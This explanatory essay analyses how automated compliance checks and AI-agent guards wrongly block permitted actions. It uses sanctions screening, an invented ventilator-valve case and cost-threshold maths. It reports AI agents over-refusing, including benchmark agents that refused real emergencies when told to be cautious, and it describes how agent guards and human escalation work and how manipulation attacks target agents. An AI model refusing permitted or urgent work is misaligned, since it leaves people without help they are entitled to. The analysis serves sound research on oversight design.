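# When an Automated Compliance Block Itself Causes Harm

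## What a compliance layer is and how its refusals do harm

A compliance layer is software that checks each proposed action against rules, lists or a model's judgement before the action takes effect, and can refuse it. Banks use this kind of check to screen payments against sanctions lists, which name people and companies that a government forbids dealing with. Organisations now put similar checks on AI agents, where the compliance layer is called a "guard". A guard is meant to stop an agent from paying a criminal, leaking a file or wiping a database, but sometimes it stops an action that nothing forbids. This harms whoever wanted the action, the party the refusal shut out, and often people affected indirectly, who never learn that a check took place.

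### Between the proposal and the effect

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model inside ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions by letting the model use tools, such as a search engine, a file system or a payment service. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST of a 2025 workshop with about 140 experts, describes this as the leading design. Some tools only read information, while others write, meaning that they change something in the world. Refusals matter most when an agent is using tools that write, and companies already have agents do a good deal of this work. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes agents that restock Walmart's warehouses and reroute its shipments, and others that manage about 40 percent of the freight forwarding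 at the logistics company Flexport.

To act, an agent's model writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to fill in, such as a payee, an account and a sum. The guard checks the call before other software carries it out. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents one such guard, distinguishes whether a call is well-formed from whether it is permitted. Permission can depend on the state of an account, on earlier actions or on what a customer has authorised. In an example from *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent may be allowed to use a transfer tool, but a particular transfer may exceed the limit.

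Guards use four kinds of components. Lists name what is always allowed or always forbidden. Fixed rules test a condition, such as a spending limit. Classifiers are models that quickly label a piece of text or an action "safe" or "unsafe". Model judges are language models that reason about the case before they answer. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, gives NeMo Guardrails as an example of programmable rules, Llama Guard as a classifier, and ShieldAgent as a system that extracts rules from policy documents and tests an agent's actions against them.

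Most designs run the checks that need the least computing first. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the guard on the company's coding agent. A list allows tools that cannot change anything, and a rule allows edits inside the user's own project. Nearly everything else goes to a fast yes-or-no filter that is instructed to err towards blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower judge that reasons at length. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic withholds the tools' output and also the agent's own explanations, so that these explanations cannot lead the judge to a bad decision. The judge therefore lacks some context. If the user never named a certain job, it cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. In August 2026 Anthropic made this guard the default on most of its plans.

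A compliance layer may allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or escalate it. A soft block is a refusal or warning that an authorised person can override, usually by giving a reason. A hard block is a refusal that nobody involved in the transaction can override at the time. Escalation passes an undecided case to a slower or better-informed judge, such as a second model or a human. Labels vary between products. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a runtime system for agents that has "require approval" and "require evidence" alongside pass, warn and block. Claude Code's settings include a "soft deny", which a user can clear by asking for that exact action, and a "hard deny", which no request can clear. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history unless the user explicitly asks for that.

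Some screening systems flag cases without blocking them. US federal agencies, for example, check the people they are about to pay against a set of databases called Do Not Pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) stresses that a match does not make a payee ineligible or automatically stop the payment. The agency is supposed to look further. If a match did stop payment automatically, eligible people could go unpaid.

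### A payment to the only valve supplier

In an invented case, a company makes ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who cannot. It buys the valves from the only firm whose valves have passed the safety tests for this ventilator model. An AI purchasing agent orders the parts and pays the invoices.

On the due date, the agent proposes to pay the valve supplier. The guard compares the supplier's name with a sanctions list and finds an unrelated shipping company whose name differs by two letters. The names are similar enough to trigger a refusal, so the guard returns a hard block with the reason "possible sanctions match". Nobody in the purchasing department can lift the block, so the payment has to wait until the compliance office, which can, reaches the case in its queue.

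The agent tries again and gets the same answer. It searches for another approved valve supplier, finds none, marks the invoice as unpaid and moves on to the next task. Unless somebody reads the log that afternoon, the buyer doesn't learn of the problem until the supplier calls.

The supplier sees only an overdue invoice. It has wages and steel to pay for, so after a few weeks it holds back the next shipment, as it would with any customer who does not pay. It could resolve the problem in an hour with its registration papers, but nobody has told it there is one. The buyer runs out of valves and the assembly line stops, leaving a row of ventilators complete except for one part. The hospitals that ordered them receive a new delivery date. They have no reason to connect the delay with two letters in a name, and they have no contract with the supplier or access to the guard.

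This harm depends on how long the block lasts and whether anyone has a substitute, and very little on the size of the invoice. Experience with coding agents therefore applies only partly. When Claude Code's guard refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system turns to the human. Anthropic reckons that a mistaken refusal therefore means a single retry, and that the agent usually finds another path. But the ventilator maker's agent has only one supplier, so it may have no other path.

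### Four sources of error, and one cost that is no error

The refusal in this story is a wrongful block, which means the layer refused an action that the rules, correctly applied, permit. Statisticians call this a false positive. The opposite error is a miss, in which the layer lets through a prohibited or harmful action. "The rules" here means the law or policy that the layer is meant to enforce. If it meant the filter's own code, a badly written filter could never be wrong, because it always follows that code.

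A wrongful block can begin with a wrong entry on the list. In January 2021 the US Treasury set out to sanction an Alessandro Bazzoni whom it linked to Venezuelan oil, and mistakenly listed a restaurant owner in Verona with the same name. The Treasury took until the end of March to remove him, according to the BBC's *Italian restaurant owner wrongly targeted by US sanctions*. A bank that refused his payments in February would have matched him to the list correctly. Better software at the bank could not have prevented the refusal, because the error was in the list itself and affected every institution that used it.

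The valve supplier is wrongly matched to a shipping company that does belong on the list. Entries with poor identifying details make such mistakes more likely. *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, a 2026 press release, reports that the US Treasury removed 84 people and entities and improved the identifying details of 22 entries. Some of the older entries lacked information needed for effective screening, such as a date or place of birth. Mondaq's *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet on Sanctions Due Diligence* explains that firms also keep "false hit lists" of customers who merely share a name with somebody on a sanctions list, which suppress repeated alerts. The ventilator maker could have put its supplier on such a list, but only after someone had noticed the first false match.

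In other cases the list and the match are both right, but the organisation's rule is broader than the law behind it. Over-compliance means refusing lawful dealings to avoid legal risk. WorldECR's *FIs should 'review policies' and avoid over-compliance, says UN Rapporteur* (2022) reports a typical form, in which a bank blocks every transaction with a sanctioned country although the law authorises some. Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council described the effect on Iranian patients with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that covers the skin in painful wounds. According to UN News' *Over-compliance with US sanctions hurting Iran's 'butterfly kids'* (2021), a Swedish manufacturer stopped shipping the bandages that reportedly work best, and banks would not finance the trade, although medical goods were exempt. As far as the experts' statement shows, people made those decisions. An automated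 guard configured with the same policy would make them faster, without anyone having to approve them.

De-risking goes further, in that a bank ends whole classes of customer relationships instead of judging each customer's risk. This has happened in Syria. The United States ended its comprehensive sanctions in June 2025, and *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the lists, states that US sanctions no longer bar most business there. Yet more than a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, Lawfare found the country still largely cut off from global finance, and a researcher quoted in Global Finance blames strict de-risking by the major banks. Some of that caution was reasonable, because Washington kept Syria on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until August 2026 and Syria's own banks are weak.

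The remaining source of error is a fault in the check itself, not a misjudgement about the payee. A fail-closed design refuses the action when the check breaks down or returns no answer. On 16 June 2026 a routine update caused a database fault in the screening service of the payments firm Currencycloud, and payments that needed a check sat in a queue. Currencycloud's *Transaction Delays* (2026) reports that the repair took two hours and that only a small number of payments missed their intended date. Google had a more serious failure in June 2025, when a change of policy data triggered faulty code in the software that checks requests to its cloud services, and customers' requests failed; Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's account. According to the copy of Google's report that its customer Ventrata published, Google promised to make that component "fail open", so that requests go through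 when the check is down. That is an easy choice for a check on usage quotas, but a sanctions screen that fails open lets forbidden payments out during every fault, and the operator is accountable for each one.

A correct block can do as much harm as any of these. Suppose the valve supplier did belong to the sanctioned shipping company. The assembly line would still stop and the hospitals would still wait, but a more accurate guard would not help. Only a licence, an exemption or a second supplier would. Some real blocks are hard to classify as correct or mistaken. A New Zealand caviar importer complained when her bank froze a payment of US$7,750 to a supplier in a region of Ukraine that was neither occupied nor under sanctions. The bank reviewed all payments involving Ukraine by hand. In *Bank within its rights to freeze payment destined for unoccupied region* (2025), the country's Banking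 Ombudsman Scheme sided with the bank, because the supplier's location did not by itself rule out a link to a sanctioned party. A pause can therefore be proper even if the payment later turns out to be lawful, though the importer still suffers the delay.

### Why wrongful blocks go uncounted

When a bank fails to block a prohibited payment, the failure can leave a public record. The British bank Vanquis took eight days to restrict a newly sanctioned customer's account, and in that time the customer withdrew £200 and spent £8.99. The bank reported itself to the UK sanctions office, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK OFSI Enforcement Underscores Need for Effective Sanctions Screening and Controls*, and the office published a notice that rated the breach "moderately severe", according to AMLP Forum's *OFSI issues disclosure notice to Vanquis Bank Ltd*. Bank of Scotland paid a £160,000 fine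 over 24 payments worth £77,383 after its screening missed a variant spelling, as MPA's *Russian sanctions breach costs Bank of Scotland £160,000* reports. Nobody publishes a notice when a bank wrongly holds back a lawful £208.99, so a compliance manager who reads only the enforcement record will reasonably conclude that blocking is the safe choice.

Records about AI agents also focus on harmful actions rather than wrongful refusals. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which an agent did too much, such as deleting shared code or uploading an engineer's login token. Foley & Lardner warn manufacturers of four scenarios, from surplus stock to spoiled goods, and in all four the agent takes a wrong action. Guards do log their refusals, but somebody still has to find out whether the refused action was permitted and what happened because it wasn't taken. A refusal may also be missing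 from the place where a user would look for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code's guard returns no verdict, the software denies the action without listing it under "Recently denied".

So wrongful blocks come to light mostly when someone complains. In the case *DRN-5899318*, a British company told the Financial Ombudsman Service that NatWest had frozen its account three times since February 2025 over payments from a client of four years, and that it lost money on exchange rates each time. Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology newsletter O'Reilly Radar, used an agent to gather the day's technology news until the model's safeguards flagged the task as a possible cyber threat. After asking the model, his best guess was that the cause was the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the description of one website. Loukides can complain in his column,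 but the valve supplier does not even know that a block exists. That knowledge is the first element of recourse, the means by which a blocked party learns of the block and its reason, contests it, and has it reversed or repaired. Nicholas Turner, a sanctions lawyer who spoke to the BBC about the Bazzoni case, said that the targets of such mistakes are often completely innocent and can need months and a great deal of money to sort them out.

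Even a complete log of refusals would not be enough to judge how well a layer works. Suppose it checks 10,000 payments and 10 are violations, a base rate of one in a thousand. The layer blocks 9 of the violations and 100 of the 9,990 permitted payments. Its false-block rate, the share of permitted actions that it blocks, is about 1 percent, but 100 of its 109 blocks, or 92 percent, are wrong. A vendor and a customer could therefore quote very different error rates and both be right. To calculate either rate, someone has to review the cases and establish which payments the rules allowed.

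Hardly anyone has studied suppliers whom AI agents have wrongly excluded. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* finds little dedicated research on any use of AI in public procurement. It describes Alice, a Brazilian system whose alerts led officials to suspend or cancel bids worth around €1.5 billion between 2019 and 2022. The OECD counts this as a success, and it may well be one, but the report gives no figure for how many of the suspended bids were sound.

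Much of the evidence on wrongful blocks comes from older systems. Banks have screened names for long enough to know roughly how often the matches are false, and online platforms publish how many removed posts they restore on appeal. Economists have studied what happens to firms that lose a bank or a trading partner through no fault of their own. Hospitals have run trials of prescribing software with hard stops, and courts have ruled on what an excluded party is entitled to know. The evidence on agents is newer and consists mainly of developers' own operating records and laboratory tests in which researchers know the right answer in advance. Neither source records how a refused payment affects the supplier or the hospital.

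## The expected cost of blocking, allowing and asking

A compliance layer rarely has proof that an action is forbidden. It has weaker evidence, such as a name that resembles another name or a model's estimate, so someone has to decide how much suspicion justifies a refusal. The usual method is to compare expected costs, meaning each possible loss multiplied by its probability. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) works out this comparison for software that sorts cases into two classes, and the result applies almost unchanged to a compliance layer.

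### The threshold for blocking

Write p for the probability that a proposed action is a violation, C_miss for the cost of letting a violation through, and C_block for the cost of refusing a permitted action. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_miss, since it does harm only if the action is a violation. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, since a refusal is wrongful only if the action is permitted. Blocking is cheaper when

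p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

and the two options cost the same at the threshold

p* = C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

The guard should block an action if the probability that it is unlawful is above a threshold, p*, and allow it if the probability is below p*. If wrongly blocking a lawful action costs the same as allowing an unlawful one, p* is 50 percent. If allowing an unlawful action costs 99 times as much, p* is 1 percent, and the guard will block actions that are 98 percent likely to be lawful.

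The threshold also varies with the size of the transaction. In Elkan's example, a card issuer gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because doing so annoys the customer. If the issuer approves, it earns 2 percent on a legitimate purchase and loses the whole sum on a fraudulent one. It should therefore refuse a $10 purchase only when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40 percent, but a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds about 4 percent. The calculation includes the issuer's $20 loss from annoying a customer but not the harm to the customer, who might be stranded at a petrol station with a card that doesn't work.

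### What a match is worth

The rule needs a value for p, and people easily mistake a match for strong evidence. As in the earlier example of 10,000 payments, most blocks are wrong when violations are rare. If 10 of 10,000 suppliers are prohibited, a screen that blocks 99 percent of them and 1 percent of the rest will block about 110 suppliers, and each has only about a 9 percent chance of being prohibited.

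Better detection would hardly change this, because the system already catches nearly every violation. Lowering the false-block rate would help more. If it fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, about half of the flagged suppliers would actually be prohibited. The screen is still informative at the current rate, since a flag raises a supplier's chance of being prohibited from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.001 percent.

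A low base rate also distorts the scores of a model judge or classifier, because developers often train it on an artificial mix with many more violations than occur in practice. Elkan derives the correction. Suppose half the training cases were violations, but only one real payment in a thousand is. If the classifier gives a payment a score of 90 percent, the true probability of a violation is about 0.9 percent. An operator who skips the correction may be nearly certain that the supplier's payment is a violation when the odds are more than a hundred to one against it.

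### Pricing the valve payment

Invented figures can show what a wrong decision would cost when the ventilator maker pays its only valve supplier. If the supplier is prohibited and the guard allows the payment, the mistake costs $2 million. If the supplier is lawful and the guard blocks the payment, the buyer loses $20,000, the supplier $200,000 and the hospitals $280,000, a total of $500,000.

The threshold for blocking is 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1 percent, when only the buyer's costs count, and 500,000 / 2,500,000, or 20 percent, when everyone's do. The flagged supplier, at 9 percent, lies between the two. Allowing the payment has an expected cost of about $180,000. Blocking it has an expected cost of $18,000 to the buyer and $455,000 to everyone together, so a guard that counts only the buyer's costs blocks the payment, while one that counts everyone's allows it.

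This result depends on what the $2 million includes. If it is only the fine, and the payment would also help fund a war, the true cost of a miss is higher. Above roughly $5 million, blocking at 9 percent becomes right even when everyone's costs are counted. The hospitals' losses have the opposite effect. The hospitals go without ventilators even when the block is correct, so C_miss should be the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct block. Elkan warns that people easily write down contradictory costs by measuring them from different starting points. If the $300,000 cost to the buyer and the hospitals applies to correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, the threshold rises from 20 to about 23 percent.

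When a buyer can switch to a competitor, the competitor gains much of what the blocked supplier loses, so the total cost is smaller than the supplier's own loss. The valve maker has no approved competitor, so no such gain offsets its $200,000 loss.

### Why the operator blocks too much

This can happen even when the buyer is careful, because its decision is right given the costs it bears itself. Between 1 and 20 percent, it will block payments that it would allow if it also had to pay for the supplier's and the hospitals' losses.

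Raising the fine widens the gap. With a $20 million penalty, the buyer's threshold falls to about 0.1 percent, which is the chance that a given supplier on the list is prohibited before anyone has checked it. The buyer can then rationally turn away all unscreened suppliers, and would do so at a smaller fine for those from a country with a higher base rate. De-risking can therefore be a sensible response to one-sided penalties.

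Making the operator compensate the people it wrongly blocks would raise its threshold to 20 percent. Cutting the cost of a miss to $80,000 would have the same effect, but the buyer would then have little reason to pay for a good screening system. Some operators instead block too rarely. If the buyer expects the regulator to notice only one miss in twenty, it will count each miss as a $100,000 loss and block only above 17 percent, even if each miss costs the public the full $2 million.

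*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) mathematically models a firm that screens applicants, some of whom cheat, and assumes that checking costs money and sometimes flags an honest applicant. A firm that does not bear the harm of these false accusations checks little and penalises severely, while a planner who counts that harm checks more and penalises less. If the result carries over to compliance, the firm's choice corresponds to a crude name match followed by a hard block, while the planner would pay for a better match and impose a milder consequence. The result is theoretical and does not measure how real operators behave.

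### The option of asking

The operator can also have someone investigate before deciding. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule for a system in which an error costs 1 and declining costs c. The system should decide only when the probability of one class is above 1 − c or below c. With c at 0.2, it declines when that probability is between 20 and 80 percent. Doctors face the same choice when they can withhold a treatment, give it, or order a test first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds and recommends the test only when the probability of disease falls between them.

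Suppose a human review of the valve payment costs $500 and is perfect and instant. Asking beats allowing when p × $2 million exceeds $500, so p must be above 0.025 percent. If we count only the buyer's costs, asking beats blocking when (1 − p) × $20,000 exceeds $500, so p must be below 97.5 percent. If we count everyone's costs, that upper limit rises to 99.9 percent. The flagged supplier's p of 9 percent is well inside both ranges, so the buyer, the supplier and the hospitals all prefer asking. A cheap and accurate review removes most of the conflict over who bears which cost.

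Real reviews take time and go wrong. Let D be the cost of making a lawful payment wait, m the share of violations that the reviewer approves, and f the share of lawful payments that the reviewer refuses. The expected cost of asking is then

$500 + p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × [f × C_block + (1 − f) × D].

Clinicians use the same calculation for an imperfect test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* weights each outcome by how often the test finds the disease and how often it correctly rules the disease out. The table below shows when asking has the lowest expected cost, assuming that the cost of a wait is a tenth that of a full block and that the reviewer approves 10 percent of violations and refuses 5 percent of lawful payments. These rates are illustrative, though trials have measured how often real reviewers err.

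| Kind of review | Ask when p is between (buyer's costs) | Ask when p is between (everyone's costs) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect and instant | 0.025% and 97.5% | 0.025% and 99.9% |
| Perfect but slow | 0.12% and 97.2% | 2.5% and 99.9% |
| Instant but fallible | 0.08% and 8.4% | 1.4% and 70.3% |
| Slow and fallible | 0.19% and 7.6% | 3.9% and 68.0% |

Delay mostly raises the lower limit of the range of violation probabilities in which asking is best, because nearly all the low-probability cases are lawful payments that are delayed unnecessarily. Reviewer error mostly reduces the upper limit, because each approved violation costs $2 million. With a fallible reviewer, the 9 percent case falls just outside the buyer's range, so the buyer's incentive to over-block also becomes an incentive not to ask. Blocking outright saves the buyer about $1,200, but a review would have cut the expected loss to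 everyone from $455,000 to about $41,000.

Asking about everything also costs too much. A sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lets agents read and draft freely but sends every order, payment and deletion to human review because these actions are irreversible. In the supplier example, reviewing all 10,000 suppliers would cost $5 million. Reviewing only the 110 that the screen flags would cost $55,000, plus an expected $200,000 for violations that the screen misses. If every supplier were as hard to replace as the valve maker, hard-blocking all 110 would cost all parties a combined $50 million or so, compared with $20 million for having no screen.

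Reviewers also get tired, although most models don't account for this. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers typically treat the cost of declining to make a prediction as constant even though it may vary. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a set number of cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. The guard had to sort 125 actions of a coding agent, many of them chosen to be difficult. When the reviewer could judge 25 cases before tiring, escalating every action let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64 percent of the actions let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. The exact percentages mean little, because the guard was weak and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people. But it is plausible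 that each query about a harmless action uses up attention the reviewer will need for a dangerous one.

Sometimes the agent decides when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that it should ask whenever its probability of being right falls below 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, it should ask below 75 percent. The paper also reports tests of eight language models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and estimates the accuracy at which each one asked for review half the time. This threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, both from the same developer. Size did not predict the threshold among the eight models, so an operator would have to measure it for any new model, including the stronger ones now available.

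Models can be trained to weigh these costs. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated the costs and gave GPT-5-mini more room to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 percent. They also trained a small Qwen model on worked cost calculations, and it made almost no mistakes. However, the prompt in those tests supplied the probability of being right. When the prompt omitted it, the trained model made up a figure and its score dropped to about 84 percent.

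### Errors across many checks and many buyers

The calculations so far cover one decision, but an agent may pass through hundreds of checks as it works. One agent guard's operating record shows a false-block rate of 0.4 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 200 independent checks is 55 percent (1 − 0.996^200). To bring that down to 5 percent, the guard would have to wrongly block only about one in 3,900 permitted actions. Wrongful blocks may not matter much for a coding agent that simply tries another route, but a shipment that needs a licence, insurance, freight and payment stops at the first refusal.

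Real checks are not fully independent, because a supplier whose name resembles a listed one will probably trigger the same match every time. The average is still 0.8 per 200 checks, but the wrongful blocks fall repeatedly on the same few firms.

The same thing happens across buyers. Suppose ten buyers each screen the 9,990 lawful suppliers with a false-block rate of 1 percent. If they use ten unrelated systems, about 955 suppliers lose at least one buyer, and nearly all of those lose exactly one. The chance that a given supplier loses all ten is one in a hundred billion billion. If the buyers share one system, about 100 suppliers lose all ten. Either way, about 1,000 relationships are broken, but a firm can usually survive losing one customer in ten and probably can't survive losing all of them.

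This raises C_block. If closure costs the supplier $10 million, its loss per buyer is $1 million instead of $200,000, and the threshold calculated from everyone's costs rises from 20 to 39 percent. No buyer can see this increase in its own accounts, because the cost of its refusal depends on what the other nine do.

Creel and Hellman have called systems that decide for a whole sector "algorithmic leviathans". They worry that a person rejected by one firm's algorithm can normally try another firm, but that this doesn't help if every firm uses the same algorithm. According to Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Creel and Hellman would even make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a separate problem. In their model, two firms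 hire in turn from the same pool, and each does better individually by adopting a shared ranking that is more accurate than its own judgement. But together they can end up with worse hires, because the second firm gets the shared ranking's runner-up instead of assessing the remaining candidates independently.

Hiring records suggest that coinciding rejections happen in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examines about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the screening vendor pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the vendor's models recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The overlap came mostly from different models scoring the same stored results from the same assessment games. Some employers shared an identical model, but very few people applied to more than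 one employer using the same model. In an earlier experiment with 108 large US firms that did not all rely on one vendor, multiple rejections occurred about as often as chance predicts. The pymetrics data do not show how many of the rejected applicants were suitable, so the 4 percent cannot be read as a rate of shared mistakes.

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger, because when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to total welfare in its model of a hiring market. But Hedden and Raghavan concede that their argument fails when each firm accepts everyone above a fixed pass mark. A compliance check works that way. It has no quota of approvals to fill, so wrongly blocking one supplier does not free a place for another.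 The argument still partly applies when the buyer must place the order somewhere and can choose a competitor. Hedden and Raghavan also note that a single algorithm makes faults easier to find and remove. Correcting a shared screening system could restore all ten of the supplier's customers at once, if somebody knows to ask for the correction.

Buying models from different vendors doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)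 reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though some of those questions may have leaked into the training data.

This matters for escalation too, because many guards pass doubtful cases to a second model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that ten forecasting agents running on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. None of these tests involved compliance decisions, but a second opinion from a similar model probably removes fewer wrongful blocks than one would expect from multiplying the two models' error rates.

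### Objections to weighing the costs

Many people will refuse to weigh expected costs in the worst cases. On their view, a bank should not finance a massacre even if the expected benefits outweigh the costs, and anyone who asks how large the benefits would have to be has misunderstood the prohibition. They can accept that the supplier's losses are real and still hold that no amount of loss could justify the violation.

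But a guard almost never acts on certainty. Even after a clean screen, each supplier in the example has a 0.001 percent chance of being prohibited. If any chance at all triggers the prohibition, the company can't pay anybody, and if only certainty triggers it, it hardly ever applies. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes how absolutists can avoid this problem by ignoring sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But then someone has to choose the cut-off, and small chances add up. Across all the suppliers that pass the screen, the probability that at least one is prohibited is still about 10 percent. The objection also applies to both errors, because if a patient dies when the ventilator comes late, $280,000 does not capture that harm either.

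There is still a good case for deciding some narrow classes of action in advance. If allowing a harmful action would cost $10 billion and blocking a legitimate one would cost $500,000, blocking has the lower expected cost once the probability of harm exceeds about 0.005 percent. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely while an agent waits for an answer. A person who badly wants the action will also bring arguments and forged documents to whoever can approve it, and removing the override protects against a clever argument for an action that must not happen.

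Other critics agree that expected costs should be weighed but doubt that anyone can do it, because the probabilities are often unknown. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) raises this problem for Chow's rule, which assumes that the probabilities are fully known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that systematic bias in the estimates raises the expected cost, and that larger bias raises it further.

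The best reply is that the guard only needs to know which side of a threshold a case falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* explains. The decisions above are the same whether the valve supplier's probability is 4 percent or 15 percent. At both values, the buyer would block if it counted only its own costs, allowing would be better if everyone's costs were counted, and a cheap, accurate review would be better than either. The dispute in that case is about whose losses count. An operator can also learn its base rate by investigating a random sample of blocked and allowed payments. The objection still holds for a new kind of harm with no past cases, where the operator has to rely on judgement about how bad a miss could be.

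A fixed rule may also deter people where case-by-case weighing does not. If a guard is more lenient whenever a refusal would do great harm, a sanctioned company has a reason to make itself the sole source of some hospital part. This is a serious problem for any rule that takes the hospitals' losses into account, and it justifies adding the effect on future violators to C_miss.

Deterrence does not justify blocking without limit. A sanctioned firm changes its behaviour because honest firms fare better than it does, and every wrongful block narrows that difference. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, the screening firm's accuracy is highest at the lowest level of auditing that deters cheating. Auditing beyond that level only flags more honest applicants, and eventually the qualified ones stop applying. An operator can also be predictable without a hard block on every match, by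 announcing that it will pause every partial name match for review and refuse every confirmed match.

A hard block is therefore right when the evidence is close to conclusive and nobody in the transaction has the authority to permit the action, for example when the supplier's registration number, and not just its name, matches the sanctions entry. It is also right when a miss would be catastrophic and irreversible, legitimate uses are few, and a reviewer would be too slow or too easy to deceive. A valve maker whose name differs by two letters from that of a sanctioned shipping company meets neither condition, and spending $500 would settle whether they are the same company.

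## Controlled tests of guards on AI agents

Researchers in a controlled test know which actions a guard should block, so they can count wrongful blocks as well as misses. Many earlier tests counted only the attacks that got through, so a guard that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

Newer tests are harder to pass by refusing. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios for office agents. The scenarios in each pair have the same request and documents but differ in one fact about permission, so the agent should act in one and refuse in the other. It passes only if it gets both right, so an agent that always refuses scores zero. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to retail service agents. An agent fails if it resists a customer's manipulation but then refuses the same customer's legitimate request. The two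 defences the researchers tried cut failures under attack by only 8 to 9 percent on average, and did not reliably improve a score that also counts success on legitimate tasks.

### Agents that refuse emergencies

*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tests agents in a simulated public-safety control room, where they can dispatch responders, send public alerts, search citizens' records or hand a case to a human. The 190 scenarios draw on real emergency-call transcripts and disaster messages. In 40, the emergency is real and urgent, and in 38, the report is too vague to justify an alert. In the other 112, an attacker tries to make the agent ignore an emergency or do something unwarranted.

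The paper calls a missed emergency a "false negative". For a compliance layer the labels are the other way round. Refusing to send help that is needed is a wrongful block, or false positive, and letting an unwarranted alert go out is a miss. The harm score adds up both errors:

H = (1/N) × Σ (c_emergency × u + c_unwarranted × o)

Here N is the number of scenarios, u is 1 if the agent fails to act on a real emergency, o is 1 if it carries out a forbidden action, and the two c's are the penalties the authors assigned to these two errors.

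Each model ran first without a defence, then with an instruction to escalate instead of acting when in doubt, and then with a gate. The gate scanned outside text for known signs of manipulation. If it found one, it sent the agent's next consequential action to a human; otherwise, it let the agent proceed. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran all 190 scenarios under each condition, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each ran a subset of 45, for a total of 840 episodes.

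| Model | Condition | Real emergencies refused | Attacks that succeeded | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | No defence | 37.5% | 2.7% | 0.85 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Told to be cautious | 65.0% | 1.8% | 1.33 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Gate | 35.0% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | No defence | 44.4% | 3.7% | 1.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Told to be cautious | 100% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Gate | 44.4% | 3.7% | 1.00 |
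| GPT-5 | No defence | 62.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | Told to be cautious | 100% | 0% | 1.60 |
| GPT-5 | Gate | 37.5% | 0% | 0.60 |

The cautious instruction produced the most harm on all three models, and the gate did best or tied for best. Caution changed the attack success rate by at most 3.7 percentage points, which on Sonnet was one attack out of 27. Attacks rarely worked even without the cautious instruction, so it could prevent few of them, but it could wrongly refuse many emergencies. Yusuf and colleagues prove that, in general, extra caution increases harm whenever refusing the additional emergencies does more harm than the averted attacks would have done.

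The authors chose the penalties for each type of error, but the ranking would be the same whatever their size. No agent sent an unwarranted alert in any episode that ran, so all nine harm scores fit a penalty of nine points for each missed emergency and nothing else. The experiment therefore never really tested the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. With a model that was quick to raise false alarms, the cautious instruction might have prevented enough of them to justify the missed emergencies.

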